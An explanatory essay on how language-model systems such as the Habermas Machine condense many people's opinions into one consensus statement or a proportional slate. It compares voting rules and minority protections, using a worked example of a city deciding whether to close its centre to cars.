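# One Consensus Statement or a Proportional Set of Statements as the Output of Collective Input

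## What a process of collective input can return

A process of collective input asks many people the same question, lets them answer in their own words and condenses the answers into a text short enough to read and use. There may be a hundred or a thousand answers, and the text has to fit on about a page. City councils and ministries run such processes as public consultations, and companies that build AI models have begun to run them too. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) notes that Meta and OpenAI have both sought public input on open questions, such as how far an assistant like ChatGPT should adapt to its user's tastes.

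That page can hold a single text that most participants endorse, or several texts, one for each sizeable part of the group, with more room for the larger parts. The same answers and much the same software can produce either, so somebody has to choose, and the choice affects whose views appear on the page.

### From the question to the reader

The organiser's choice of question determines a good part of the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that poll answers can shift with the wording. Longer formats have the same problem. Citizens' assemblies bring a cross-section of the public together, sometimes for months, but Revel and Pénigaud (2025) write in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the issues their sponsors give them.

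Participants then write their answers. In a survey on abortion policy that Fish and colleagues ran in August 2024, people wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each and took a median of 26 minutes. They compare this with an earlier experiment in which participants had five minutes and wrote 10 to 200 words. The difference matters because every later step relies on these texts, and someone else has to guess whatever a participant leaves out.

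The next step, aggregation, consists of drafting candidate statements and choosing among them. *Habermolt* (2026) compares ten aggregation methods and sorts them by who does each task. In the simplest family, a language model reads all the opinions and writes one consensus statement in a single call, so drafting and choosing happen in one step that nobody can inspect. Other methods keep a pool of candidates and use a separate rule to pick from it.

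The choice of rule can change the outcome even when everyone's preferences stay the same. Revel and Pénigaud give a case with seven voters and three options. Four voters rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* third; two rank *b*, *c*, *a*; and one ranks *c*, *b*, *a*. If the rule counts only first places, *a* wins with four. If it gives two points for a first place and one for a second (the Borda count), *b* wins by nine points to eight. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that no collective will exists independently of the procedure that measures it, and that the best any procedure can offer is a reasonable representation. On that view, an output is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the rule that produced it, whether it contains one statement or several.

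The output may go to a council, a ministry, the staff of an AI company, or sometimes the participants themselves, and it can only be as long as they are willing to read. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, treat this as a trade-off, since more statements can capture finer distinctions but take more effort to absorb. Their method takes a total word budget, such as 100 words, and divides it among as many statements as are needed to represent the participants' opinions.

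### Consensus statements and slates

A *consensus statement* is a single text that a process selects for broad endorsement and returns on behalf of the whole group. A *slate* is a short set of statements returned together, which may contradict one another. The number of statements in a slate is its size, written k in the literature.

A consensus statement must find common ground in a single text, but a slate of statements need not. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) observes that this allows a slate to guarantee something to minorities, because a minority can have its own statement without anyone else having to accept it. The people behind such a statement form a *bloc*, a set of participants whose views are close enough for one statement to express them well. Some systems infer blocs from how people vote and others start from demographic groups,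 which can produce quite different blocs from the same participants.

A slate may still mislead readers about how many people hold each view. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who share one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement of equal length for each side covers everyone, but a reader would think the group was evenly split. A *proportional slate* gives each bloc statements in proportion to its size. Fish and colleagues define a formal test for this, called balanced justified representation.

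Comparing outputs requires a number for how well a statement captures a participant's view, called the *utility* of the statement for that person. Fish and colleagues measure it by asking respondents how well a text captures their viewpoint, on a seven-level scale: 0 ("very poorly"), 1 ("poorly"), 2 ("moderately"), 3 ("well"), 4 ("very well"), 5 ("excellently") and 6 ("exceptionally"). They deliberately made the scale lopsided, with "well" at the midpoint, so that people would distinguish between texts they broadly agree with and texts that match their view in detail.

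Utility in this sense measures how well a text fits a person's view, so a low score is weak evidence of how much that person would lose if somebody acted on the text. Adding scores across people also assumes that one participant's 4 equals another's. Tessler and colleagues call that assumption questionable and point out that adding scores rewards participants who overstate how strongly they feel.

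### One hundred people and a city centre

Suppose a city asks 100 people whether it should close its centre to private cars, and their answers fall into three blocs. Bloc P, with 55 people, wants the closure. Bloc Q, with 30, wants the streets to stay open. Bloc R, with 15, cares most about reaching the centre without climbing steps, and wants problems with the buses fixed first. There are five candidate statements, and for simplicity everyone in a bloc gives them the same scores.

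| Statement | Bloc P (55 people) | Bloc Q (30 people) | Bloc R (15 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the centre to private cars | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B: keep it open | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| C: close it at weekends | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| V: make the centre pleasant and accessible | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D: first provide step-free buses | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Statement A captures bloc P's view exceptionally, B captures Q's, and D captures R's, but each scores 0 or 1 with everyone outside its bloc. C does much better across the group because 70 people find that it captures their view very well, though the 30 in Q find that it does so only moderately.

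V is the only statement that reaches "well" with all 100 people, so by the wording of the scale one could say that it suits everyone. It does this by not mentioning cars. People who want the streets closed and people who want them open can both sign it, so the council would learn nothing from it. At the next step up, "very well", V keeps only the 30 people in Q, and no statement in the table reaches that level with the whole group. Tessler and colleagues expect this to get worse in larger groups, where a process that optimises for endorsement may produce short, bland statements of little substance.

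A slate of A, B and D would give each bloc its 6, but the council would receive three texts, two of which contradict each other. If each text took up the same space, a group of 15 people would look as large as a group of 55.

### What language models add to voting

Until recently the council could hardly have produced this table, because classical voting starts from a list of options drawn up beforehand. With only A and B on the ballot, the city votes 55 to 45 to close its centre, because the people in R very slightly prefer B to A. C cannot win, and the vote doesn't measure its support, because nobody listed it. Fish and colleagues make the same point about the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered only the status quo or a clean break.

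Online platforms had already loosened this constraint. On Polis, launched in 2014 and known for its use in Taiwan on the regulation of Uber, participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software then groups people by their voting patterns. Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, works similarly. A weekend closure can come up on such a platform if one participant thinks of it. However, most people vote on only a few of the statements. Remesh predicts the missing votes, and Revel and Pénigaud write that its predictions are reportedly right 75 to 80 per cent of the time.

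According to Fish and colleagues, language models add two abilities. They can write statements that no participant submitted, and they can estimate from a participant's own words how that participant would rate a statement he or she has never seen. The second ability makes the first useful, because without it the organizers would have to call back all 100 participants to find out whether they like a new draft.

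Fish and colleagues turn each ability into a precise request. One asks for the rating that a given participant would give to a given statement. The other names a group and a number r, and asks for the statement that makes the r-th most satisfied member of the group as satisfied as possible. In the city example, setting r to 100 selects V from the five statements, because V's least satisfied reader is more satisfied than any other statement's. Setting r to 70 selects C, and setting it to 55 selects A. The same request can thus produce anything from a text for the whole group to a text for one bloc, so the organiser is now largely free to choose between the two kinds of output. A later paper, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), treats the choice of each token, a word or a piece of one, as a collective decision.

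Fish and colleagues tested the estimates on the abortion survey, in which each of the 100 participants rated five example statements. They hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, predict it from the person's written answers and the other four ratings. Over 500 such predictions, the average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a constant guess. That is accurate enough to tell A from B for nearly anybody. It is less reliable for C and V, which are only one point apart in bloc P, though the errors should largely cancel over 55 people unless they are all in the same direction.

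The evidence on drafting is weaker because it relies on the model's predictions of how participants would rate the statements. For 1,000 random groups of four participants, Fish and colleagues compared a statement written by the model with the four that the members had written themselves, and scored each by the predicted rating of its least satisfied member. The members never saw the model's drafts. The model's draft scored higher than all four members' statements in 61.1 per cent of groups, against 20 per cent expected by chance, and the best of four drafts did so in 79.0 per cent.

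Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these figures probably understate what is possible now. But I don't expect the errors to shrink evenly.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) warn in *Position* that minority viewpoints are scarce in training data and tend to drop out of model summaries. Tessler and colleagues add that models may misread people who write in non-standard English. In the city, these problems could hurt the 15 people in R the most.

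The cost of synthesis has also fallen. A model can now read, sort and distil contributions that would otherwise require a team of trained facilitators, and Enríquez and colleagues estimate that the price of running models falls by roughly a factor of ten per year for equal quality. Teams have managed large consultations by hand, but slowly. The American consultation on the allocation of donor kidneys took 20 years. Tessler and colleagues, who describe that consultation, therefore seem to go too far when they say that a human mediator who can handle five opinions could not aggregate twenty, let alone a thousand. But no team could realistically draft dozens of rival statements and estimate every participant's reaction to each.

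### To decide, to advise or to describe

An output can be used to *decide*, to *advise* or to *describe* opinion. When it is used to decide, the text itself takes effect, for example as a city's policy or a clause in a party platform. When it is used to advise, it recommends a course to someone who remains free to take another. When it is used to describe opinion, it reports which views exist and how many people hold them, without recommending anything.

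Practitioners already separate the last two. In the OECD chapter *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė distinguishes formats that yield informed recommendations on policy questions from formats that yield citizens' opinion on them. Her other two types are the evaluation of ballot measures and permanent deliberative bodies. The city's question is typical of such processes. Urban planning is the most common topic in the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, with 43 cases.

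Researchers disagree about whether a text from a language model should ever decide an outcome. Revel and Pénigaud argue that it should not, because nobody can check how a model weighed their words in the way everybody can see how one person, one vote works. They add that a model cannot be held accountable for its choices, and that people who defer to a supposedly superior judge give up part of their standing as equals. Enríquez and colleagues also want to keep models separate from formal decisions. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements for participants to criticise, regard its texts as proposals that people may approve or reject. Fish and colleagues would let participants vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and would adopt the slate only if that vote revealed no large group that the slate had overlooked.

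These positions are closer than they look. The objections are strongest against a text that takes effect without anyone's approval, and much weaker against one that people read and then adopt in a countable vote. They still apply to some extent in that case, because whoever drafts the text determines what people get to vote on. But an output can be treated as a decision if a vote or a competent authority adopts it as written.

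What the council needs from the same 100 answers depends on its purpose. If it has promised to carry out the result, it needs an instruction about cars, and V contains none. If it wants advice, it will also want to know how firm the support for C is and why the 30 people in Q object to it. If it wants a description of opinion, C alone would be wrong, however many people would accept it, because it is no bloc's first choice. The council could receive C alone, or A, B and D with the number of people behind each. A company that writes rules for its model faces the same choice with far more people and questions. When should the output be one text, and when should it be several?

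## How a single consensus statement is made and received

Much of the evidence on how people react to a machine-written consensus statement comes from one system, the Habermas Machine. It reads the opinions of a small group, writes a statement on behalf of all the members and revises it after they have criticised it. Researchers from Google, Harvard, Yale and Oxford described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

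### The 2022 forerunner

Two years earlier, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had tested a simpler design. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, sorted them into 746 small groups and asked them questions such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Each person wrote an opinion, then rated several drafts of a group statement for agreement and quality, each on a seven-point scale. The researchers trained Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, on the drafts with high quality ratings. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how far a person with a given opinion will agree with a given text. The finished system wrote 16 drafts, predicted every member's agreement with each and returned the draft with the best score for the group.

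Turning several individual scores into one group score requires a formula, which economists call a social welfare function. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them:

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of the n members, and a higher α gives more weight to low scores. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average (the utilitarian rule). When α is infinite, only the least satisfied member's score counts (the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls). The formula is undefined when α is 1, so the n-th root of the product of all the scores is used instead (the Bernoulli-Nash rule).

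In the city from the previous section, this choice would decide the outcome. C, the weekend closure, has the highest average, at 3.40 against 3.30 for both A and V. The Rawlsian rule picks V, and so does the Bernoulli-Nash rule, though only by 3.27 to 3.25. Yet when Bakker and colleagues compared the rules with real participants, they found no reliable difference in the average or the lowest agreement rating. This may be because 16 drafts that one model writes for a handful of people rarely differ as much as the city's five statements.

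In the main tests, participants preferred the system's statements more than 70 per cent of the time over those of models that had only been given instructions, and more than 65 per cent of the time over the best opinion written by a human. In a further test, the researchers sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anybody, and those members were more likely to dissent from the result. Participants were therefore reacting at least partly to the content of the statements, not only to fluent prose.

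### Two elections, one simulated and one real

The Habermas Machine keeps the drafting model and the reward model but replaces the welfare function with an election. It therefore needs only how each person would rank the statements, so people gain less by exaggerating their preferences.

Tessler and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the question of whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each group member writes a short paragraph giving a position and the reasons for it. The drafting model uses these paragraphs to produce candidate statements, 32 for example, which differ in wording and in how they combine the opinions. The reward model then uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the candidates, and the software counts the predicted rankings as ballots.

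It counts the ranked ballots by the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every rival wins. If no candidate does, because the group's preferences run in a circle, the method uses the strength of the victories in the circle to choose a winner. In the city example, it would choose A, because 55 of the 100 people rank A first. Later researchers have proposed other rules because of results like this.

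After the simulated election, the members themselves rank the statements that the machine returned, and the one with the best combined ranking becomes the group's first statement. Any member can then write a critique of it. The machine uses the original opinions, the first statement and the critiques to draft revised statements, and runs another simulated election among them. The members rank the revised statements too, and then each member chooses between the first statement and the winning revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes per question. The members communicate only with the machine throughout, an arrangement that mediators call a caucus.

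The simulated election mattered most. When the developers removed components one at a time, the predicted rankings and the count did more than the drafting model to produce statements that groups endorsed highly. The reward model was small and already dated in 2024, but it predicted people's rankings better than a large, up-to-date model without special training because it had been trained on thousands of human judgements. The narrowness of the task may also have helped. Fish and colleagues got usable predictions from GPT-4o without special training, but they gave it much longer answers and four of each person's earlier ratings to work from.

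If an organiser pastes all the answers into a chatbot and asks for the common ground, the chatbot will write something plausible, but the organiser will have no rankings to inspect. The Habermas Machine's results are also weak evidence of how participants would receive the chatbot's text.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom and covered topics such as immigration, climate change and universal childcare, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The best-known result comes from a comparison with human mediators. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports that the researchers formed groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as the mediator. The mediator and the machine each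 wrote a group statement, and participants preferred the machine's in 56 per cent of cases.

That is a modest lead over an amateur, since the human mediators were randomly chosen participants, and a professional facilitator might have done better than they did. The 56 per cent also comes from comparisons between two texts, so it doesn't mean that 56 per cent of a group would sign the winner. The machine's advantage in speed was clearer, as it needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes. Participants also found its statements clearer and more impartial than the human ones. The developers play down any "superhuman" mediation and say the system's value lies in time, fairness and scale.

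Statements revised in response to the critiques won more approval than the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort that participants had put in by then. The critiques also gave minority opinions more weight in the text. Participants can object to specific sentences only after seeing a draft, so the second round collects information that their opening paragraphs could not contain.

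The researchers also looked at whether participants changed their own positions. Groups were less divided on the question after the machine's mediation than before it. Unmediated discussions did not reduce disagreement, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. People can also converge for bad reasons, such as pressure or a biased text, so the developers checked for both. In surveys afterwards, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint, and they frequently said they had learned about the issue and other people's views. Bias in a statement was not statistically related to how participants' beliefs changed.

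The machine was trained on the judgements of people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform, and those over 65 were under-represented among them. The researchers therefore repeated the test as a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who reflected the demographics of the United Kingdom. The main results held, and on certain topics separate groups shifted in the same direction. Groups throughout the study had at most five contributors, so the assembly did not produce a single text for all 200 people.

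The outcome had no consequences for the participants. Tessler and colleagues list as an open question whether people would still take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. The machine treats each opinion as sincere. In the city, an opponent of closure could exaggerate her opinion to pull the statement towards her side, and the developers do not yet know how well such tactics would work.

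### Endorsing a text and holding its view

The developers define the machine's goal as *common ground*, a term from linguistics for what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A participant can therefore endorse a statement as a fair account of the group's position while holding a different view.

Suppose the machine gave the city this text: "Many of us could accept closing the centre at weekends if the buses improve first, though some of us want the streets to stay open." A member of bloc Q, who wants the streets open, could reasonably approve it because it is accurate and mentions her. She could just as reasonably answer "moderately", which is a 2, if the organisers used the scale of Fish and colleagues and asked how well the text captured her own viewpoint. The scores in the city's table measure how well a text captures each person's viewpoint,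 so they cannot show how many people would approve it as an accurate account of the group's views.

The distinction matters once the text leaves the group. If 80 of the 100 people endorsed that statement, the council could report only that 80 people accepted the text as the group's statement, not that 80 per cent of residents wanted a weekend closure. Organisers who publish an endorsement figure should therefore publish the exact question with it. Tessler and colleagues describe an even weaker form of agreement, "meta-consensus", in which people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, although they don't fully agree with its content.

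Participants may also endorse a statement because they trust the machine that wrote it. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the philosophy and ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people who believe a machine is neutral may examine its statements less critically than a neighbour's. This concern is more serious because participants considered the machine more impartial. However, the 2022 study found that people whose opinions the researchers had secretly left out dissented more often, which is unlikely if they were approving whatever the machine wrote.

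### What one text can do that several cannot

A consensus statement can contain a proposal that nobody in the group made. Bakker and colleagues give a randomly chosen example in which three participants discuss speed limits. The first thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The third was mostly content with the current limits. The model's statement was that the current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter near schools and other busy pedestrian areas, and that people should learn more about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

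None of the three had suggested educating drivers, so a procedure that only picks from submitted opinions could not have produced the idea. It uses the second participant's reasons but not their conclusion, as a good mediator does when two sides cannot agree on a measure.

The same example shows what a synthesis can lose. Two of the three participants wanted at least some limits lowered, but the statement says that the limits are appropriate, so somebody who read only the statement would not guess their view. The model dates from 2022, and a current one would probably handle three short paragraphs better, but it would still have to leave something out.

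The other advantage of a single text is that the group can work on it together. When everyone criticises the same draft, an objection from one bloc changes the text for all the others, so each bloc has a reason to read what the others want. With a slate, blocs have less reason to do so, because each can refine its own statement and ignore the rest. The rise in approval after the critiques is the best evidence that joint revision works, at least in groups of five.

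Some purposes require a single statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that AI mediation could be used for party platforms, the wording of legislation and agreements between states. In these cases the parties must eventually endorse the same text, so a slate of statements could at most help them prepare.

### The objection that agreement is not deliberation

Sætra accepts the study's statistics but disputes that they measure deliberation. He writes that deliberation is a social process in which people build trust and empathy by facing one another's disagreement, and that the friction between them is often productive. The Habermas Machine removes this friction by keeping participants apart and searching for the wording that most of them will support, which Sætra considers optimisation of language rather than deliberation. He adds that theorists moved beyond rational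 consensus as the aim long ago and now give more room to pluralism and conflict. The study also did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand one another better, so the machine may have found "a linguistic compromise" and left the underlying conflict untouched.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a similar critique, which Volpe made in 2025 from within Habermas's own theory. According to the summary, Habermas never said that deliberation should aim at consensus. On Volpe's reading, consensus is a precondition for the right kind of discourse, so a system that treats it as the goal gets the theory backwards.

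In a later essay, the developers, Tessler and colleagues, concede that a caucus largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice without them. But they point out that people who never meet don't have to impress each other and may say what they really think. They also argue that the comparison should take into account that face-to-face meetings exclude nearly everyone a decision affects. They consider whether a good, lasting proposal requires personal contact to be an empirical question.

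They also cite a study of Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls, in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one. The study doesn't answer Sætra's objection, because the participants were talking to each other.

Much of the objection applies to any process that keeps participants apart. If the city had returned A, B and D as a slate, the 100 people would still not have met or had to listen to one another. The objection to making agreement the goal applies to consensus statements in particular. The developers reply that a statement may also record disagreement, for instance that the group agrees on one matter and disagrees on another. The format does allow this, but whether such a sentence survives the machine's elections depends on whether participants rank a text higher for containing it, and nothing in the procedure ensures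 that they will.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* finds a common theme in the critics' work, that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a process represents them. This does not require anybody to meet. The Habermas Machine does well on contesting and reshaping, since members criticise the text and see it change. It does less well on tracing, because members cannot tell which opinions led to which sentence or how the reward model ranked the statements on their behalf. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants these predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes, which would help a great deal.

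### Beyond groups of five

The machine wrote informative statements for five people, but its developers concede that it, too, could produce bland texts for large groups.

The blandness of a consensus statement depends on the decision rule as well as the size of the group. If one person in ten would reject a proposal and opinions are independent, a group of five will accept it unanimously about 59 per cent of the time, while the chance for a group of 100 is roughly one in 38,000. A process that seeks everyone's agreement must therefore drop nearly every specific proposal as the group grows, and it ends up with something like V. A process that needs only a majority can keep specific proposals and return a text as blunt as A, provided that somebody has drafted it.

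Large groups also make a statement harder to check. Five people can see whether a text reflects what they wrote, but with 1,000 opinions it is already hard to tell whether the machine has attributed to the group a view nobody expressed. The developers suggested that other models could help by criticising the statement. They also proposed merging statements in stages, starting with small groups, but had not yet tested this.

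There is now some evidence from larger groups, but it comes from AI agents. *Habermolt* describes a public website where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate on their behalf. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations with 2,404 opinions, about 17 per deliberation. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and the site uses the Schulze method to pick the winner, which it presents as the group's consensus.

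The researchers compared this method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. One measure was representativeness, or how often a statement expressed an agent's view better than a simple baseline text did. The other was actionability, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a direction without specifics and 4 means a commitment that names who must do what.

| Method | Representativeness (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) | Actionability (same judges) |
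|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze picks | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model call, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

*Habermolt* concludes that representativeness and actionability trade off. A statement close to everybody's view tends to become generic, and one that names an actor or a deadline loses the support of some agents. This trade-off is plausible and fits the developers' warning, but the judges disagree widely about its size. GPT-5.4 mini rated the specific statement far less representative, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it only six points less representative and almost twice as actionable. With ten deliberations and no human readers, it is too early to say how much support a group must give up to get a usable text. The comparison also varies the method and not the number of participants, so it cannot show that statements get blander as groups grow.

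The instruction to be specific made the text much more concrete, so a council that receives a vague statement can at least ask for a more specific one. *Habermolt* suggests rewriting the winning statement in this way. The participants would then have to vote again, because they had endorsed only the vaguer text.

Some of the sameness on the site was already present in the opinions before any statement was written, so no voting rule could remove it. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than opinions written after a fresh interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 (1 means the same content). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase.

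The site also lets users freely correct what their agents say, and any correction triggers a new count. But of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had ever revised one. In the Habermas Machine study, participants could critique the statements during the session, and the revised statements won more approval. A larger process that leaves revision to people's spare time may therefore lose this benefit, which is one of the main reasons for producing a single text.

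## Majority dominance in a single statement and the rules that limit it

A group that wants one statement still needs a rule for choosing among drafts. The Habermas Machine uses an election, which in the city would select a text that 45 of the 100 people think captures their view very poorly. Other rules would select a different text from the same drafts and scores.

### Three rules and three winners

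| Rule | Winner | Bloc P (55) | Bloc Q (30) | Bloc R (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | A: close the centre to private cars | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest total utility | C: close it at weekends | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Max-min | V: make the centre pleasant and accessible | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Under a *majoritarian rule*, a statement that more than half of the participants rank first always wins. A would win even if P had only 51 members, or if they only slightly preferred A to C, because rankings don't show how much a person loses by giving up a first choice. In the city, if the council received C instead of A, each member of P would lose two points, each member of Q would gain two, and each member of R would gain four.

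The highest-total rule adds up these amounts. In a move from A to C, P loses 110 points and Q and R gain 60 each, so C wins by 340 to 330. Small changes would reverse this result. If two people moved from R to P, A would win by 342 to 340. If 11 of the 55 people in P gave C a 3 instead of a 4, C would fall behind both A and V, and that one-point difference is only slightly larger than the average error of the model estimates described earlier. The rule therefore helps Q and R only when their combined gains exceed P's losses.

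A *max-min rule* is the Rawlsian rule from the previous section, under which only the least satisfied participant's score counts. V wins because nobody gives it less than 3, whereas C drops to 2 in bloc Q. Because one low score can decide the result, the rule protects every participant but also gives each one a great deal of power. If one angry member of Q changed his scores for C and V to 0, the rule would select D, the only statement that everyone would then score at 1 or more. Yet 85 people find that D captures their view poorly, and it has the lowest total score of the five statements.

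### Why the Schulze rule favours the majority

The Habermas Machine counts its ballots with the Schulze method, which Chooi and colleagues call inherently majoritarian, citing two of its formal properties. Under Condorcet consistency, a statement that beats every other statement head-to-head must win. Under the mutual majority criterion, if more than half of the voters rank every statement in a set above all the others, the winner must come from that set. With either property, 51 of 100 voters who agree can decide the result, however the other 49 vote.

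The developers chose the Schulze method for a different reason. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that they wanted a rule under which very similar drafts do not split the vote. A language model tends to write many versions of the same thought. If only first places counted, a popular position with ten versions could lose to an unpopular one with a single version. The Schulze method satisfies independence of clones, which means that adding copies of a statement does not change which position wins.

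Chooi and colleagues show how this property can hurt a minority. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral summaries and one text that insults a minority, and the voters regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable. If a slight majority prefers the insulting text, that text beats each neutral summary in turn and wins. The result would be the same with only one neutral summary, so how rarely the model writes an insult does not affect the outcome.

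They add that independence of clones is brittle because it applies only when every voter treats the copies alike. Two drafts that differ by a phrase will rarely meet that condition. They cite an election in which the Schulze method did not protect candidates that were almost clones. An organiser who chooses the method for this property therefore accepts majority dominance in exchange for a protection that may not cover real drafts.

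The insult example is a worst case because it requires a majority that would rather insult its neighbours than sign a neutral text. The Habermas Machine experiments provide some evidence on how often the Schulze method overrides minorities in ordinary use.

### How much weight minorities had in practice

Tessler and colleagues made equal representation of viewpoints one of their four research questions. They divided each group by its members' answers to an initial question on the topic, with everyone who agreed to any degree on one side and everyone who disagreed on the other. Then they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A regression looked for the mixture of the members' opinions that came closest to the winning statement:

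statement ≈ w₁ × opinion₁ + w₂ × opinion₂ + … + w₅ × opinion₅

Each weight w estimates how much one person's opinion contributed to the text. If the weights add up to 1 and the group is split four to one, a proportional weight for the one dissenter is 0.2.

Data Phoenix reports that minority opinions had a weight in the first statements that closely matched their share of the group. The critiques then raised that weight, as the previous section noted. So the machine's statements did not simply repeat the majority's view, although its voting rule would have allowed that. This fairness probably came more from the drafts than from the rule, because the drafting model saw everyone's opinions and had learned to write for the whole group, so few one-sided drafts reached the election.

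An average like this does not show that any particular minority had influence. If ten groups are each divided four to one, and the dissenter has a weight of 0.25 in eight of them and 0 in the other two, the average is exactly 0.2, which matches the dissenter's share of each group, even though two people were ignored. Chooi and colleagues make this objection and argue that a process presented as finding common ground should guarantee minorities some influence in every deliberation. The regression also measures resemblance, which is weaker than approval. A sentence that mentions a minority's argument only to dismiss it may still resemble the minority's opinion.

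Other results from the same experiments are less favourable to minorities. Tessler and colleagues asked 155 outside raters to compare the machine's statements with those of the human mediators. The raters thought the machine captured the majority's perspective better, but their ratings of how well the statements included the minority's view did not differ significantly. Support for the majority position also rose after deliberation. Data Phoenix reports pronounced shifts towards the majority even in groups where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the wording of the machine's statements may not be the cause. Consulting people separately and then showing them a group text may be enough to produce the shift.

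*The Peacemaking Machine*, from The GovLab, a research centre that studies governance and technology, warns that the system could favour majority opinions and subtly marginalise others. It also reports that Bakker and Tessler, two of the system's developers, acknowledge the problem of bias in AI mediation.

### A veto in proportion to size

The guarantee that Chooi and colleagues propose comes from the economist Hervé Moulin, who described it in 1981. The idea is that a group with 30 per cent of the participants should be able to rule out roughly the 30 per cent of statements it likes least. Formally, a coalition T out of n participants can block a statement if there is a set S of other statements that every member of T prefers to it, and

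share of all statements that are in S > 1 − |T|/n

where |T| is the number of people in the coalition. The *proportional veto core* contains the statements that no coalition can block. A small coalition can block a text only if its members prefer nearly everything else, while a large one needs fewer alternatives.

The city has five statements, so each counts for 20 per cent. The table gives the coalition with the strongest case against each one.

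| Statement | Coalition | What all its members prefer | Share it needs | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Q and R (45%) | B, C, V and D (80%) | more than 55% | yes |
| B | P (55%) | A, C, V and D (80%) | more than 45% | yes |
| C | P (55%) | A (20%) | more than 45% | no |
| V | P (55%) | A and C (40%) | more than 45% | no |
| D | P and Q (85%) | C and V (40%) | more than 15% | yes |

C and V survive, but the statement a majoritarian rule would choose does not, because both Q and R rank it last. If P had more than 60 members instead of 55, they could block V too.

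Bloc Q could have blocked A alone, because it prefers 80 per cent of the statements to A and needs more than 70 per cent. Bloc R could not, because a group of 15 people needs to prefer more than 85 per cent of the statements, and the four others make up only 80 per cent. With five statements, no group of 20 people or fewer can block anything. R is protected from A only because Q also dislikes it. More drafts would help R, which could block its 14 least favourite statements if there were 100 with equal weight.

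The core can contain several statements, so an organiser needs a way to choose among them. Chooi and colleagues suggest the Borda count, which gives a statement one point each time a voter ranks another statement below it. In the city example, C wins with 270 points to V's 230.

A veto does not let a minority add its own proposal to the output. R, for example, wants step-free buses before anything else, but the core excludes D, the statement with that demand. A bloc that wants its own position included needs a slate of statements instead of a single one.

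### When the supply of drafts has no end

A language model can always write another draft, so a rule that counts statements needs some adjustment. Chooi and colleagues replace the count with a probability. They treat the model and its instructions as a fixed source of drafts and write μ(S) for the chance that the next draft belongs to the set S. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer everything in S to it and

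μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

The small number ε is a tolerance that makes blocking harder. Without it, the core can be empty, for instance if the participants agree that every possible text has a better alternative. With any tolerance above zero, the core always contains at least one statement.

The tolerance also gives each statement a score, its *critical ε*, which is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition can block it, so 0 is best. In the city example with equal weights, C and V score 0, A and D score 0.25, and B scores 0.35. In the insult example, the neutral summaries make up 99 per cent of the model's output, so any group with more than 1 per cent of the participants can block the insulting text.

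To find a statement in this core, the software first uses the model to generate a batch of drafts. It then picks a participant at random, removes the remaining draft that person likes least, and repeats this elimination with another random participant until one draft is left.

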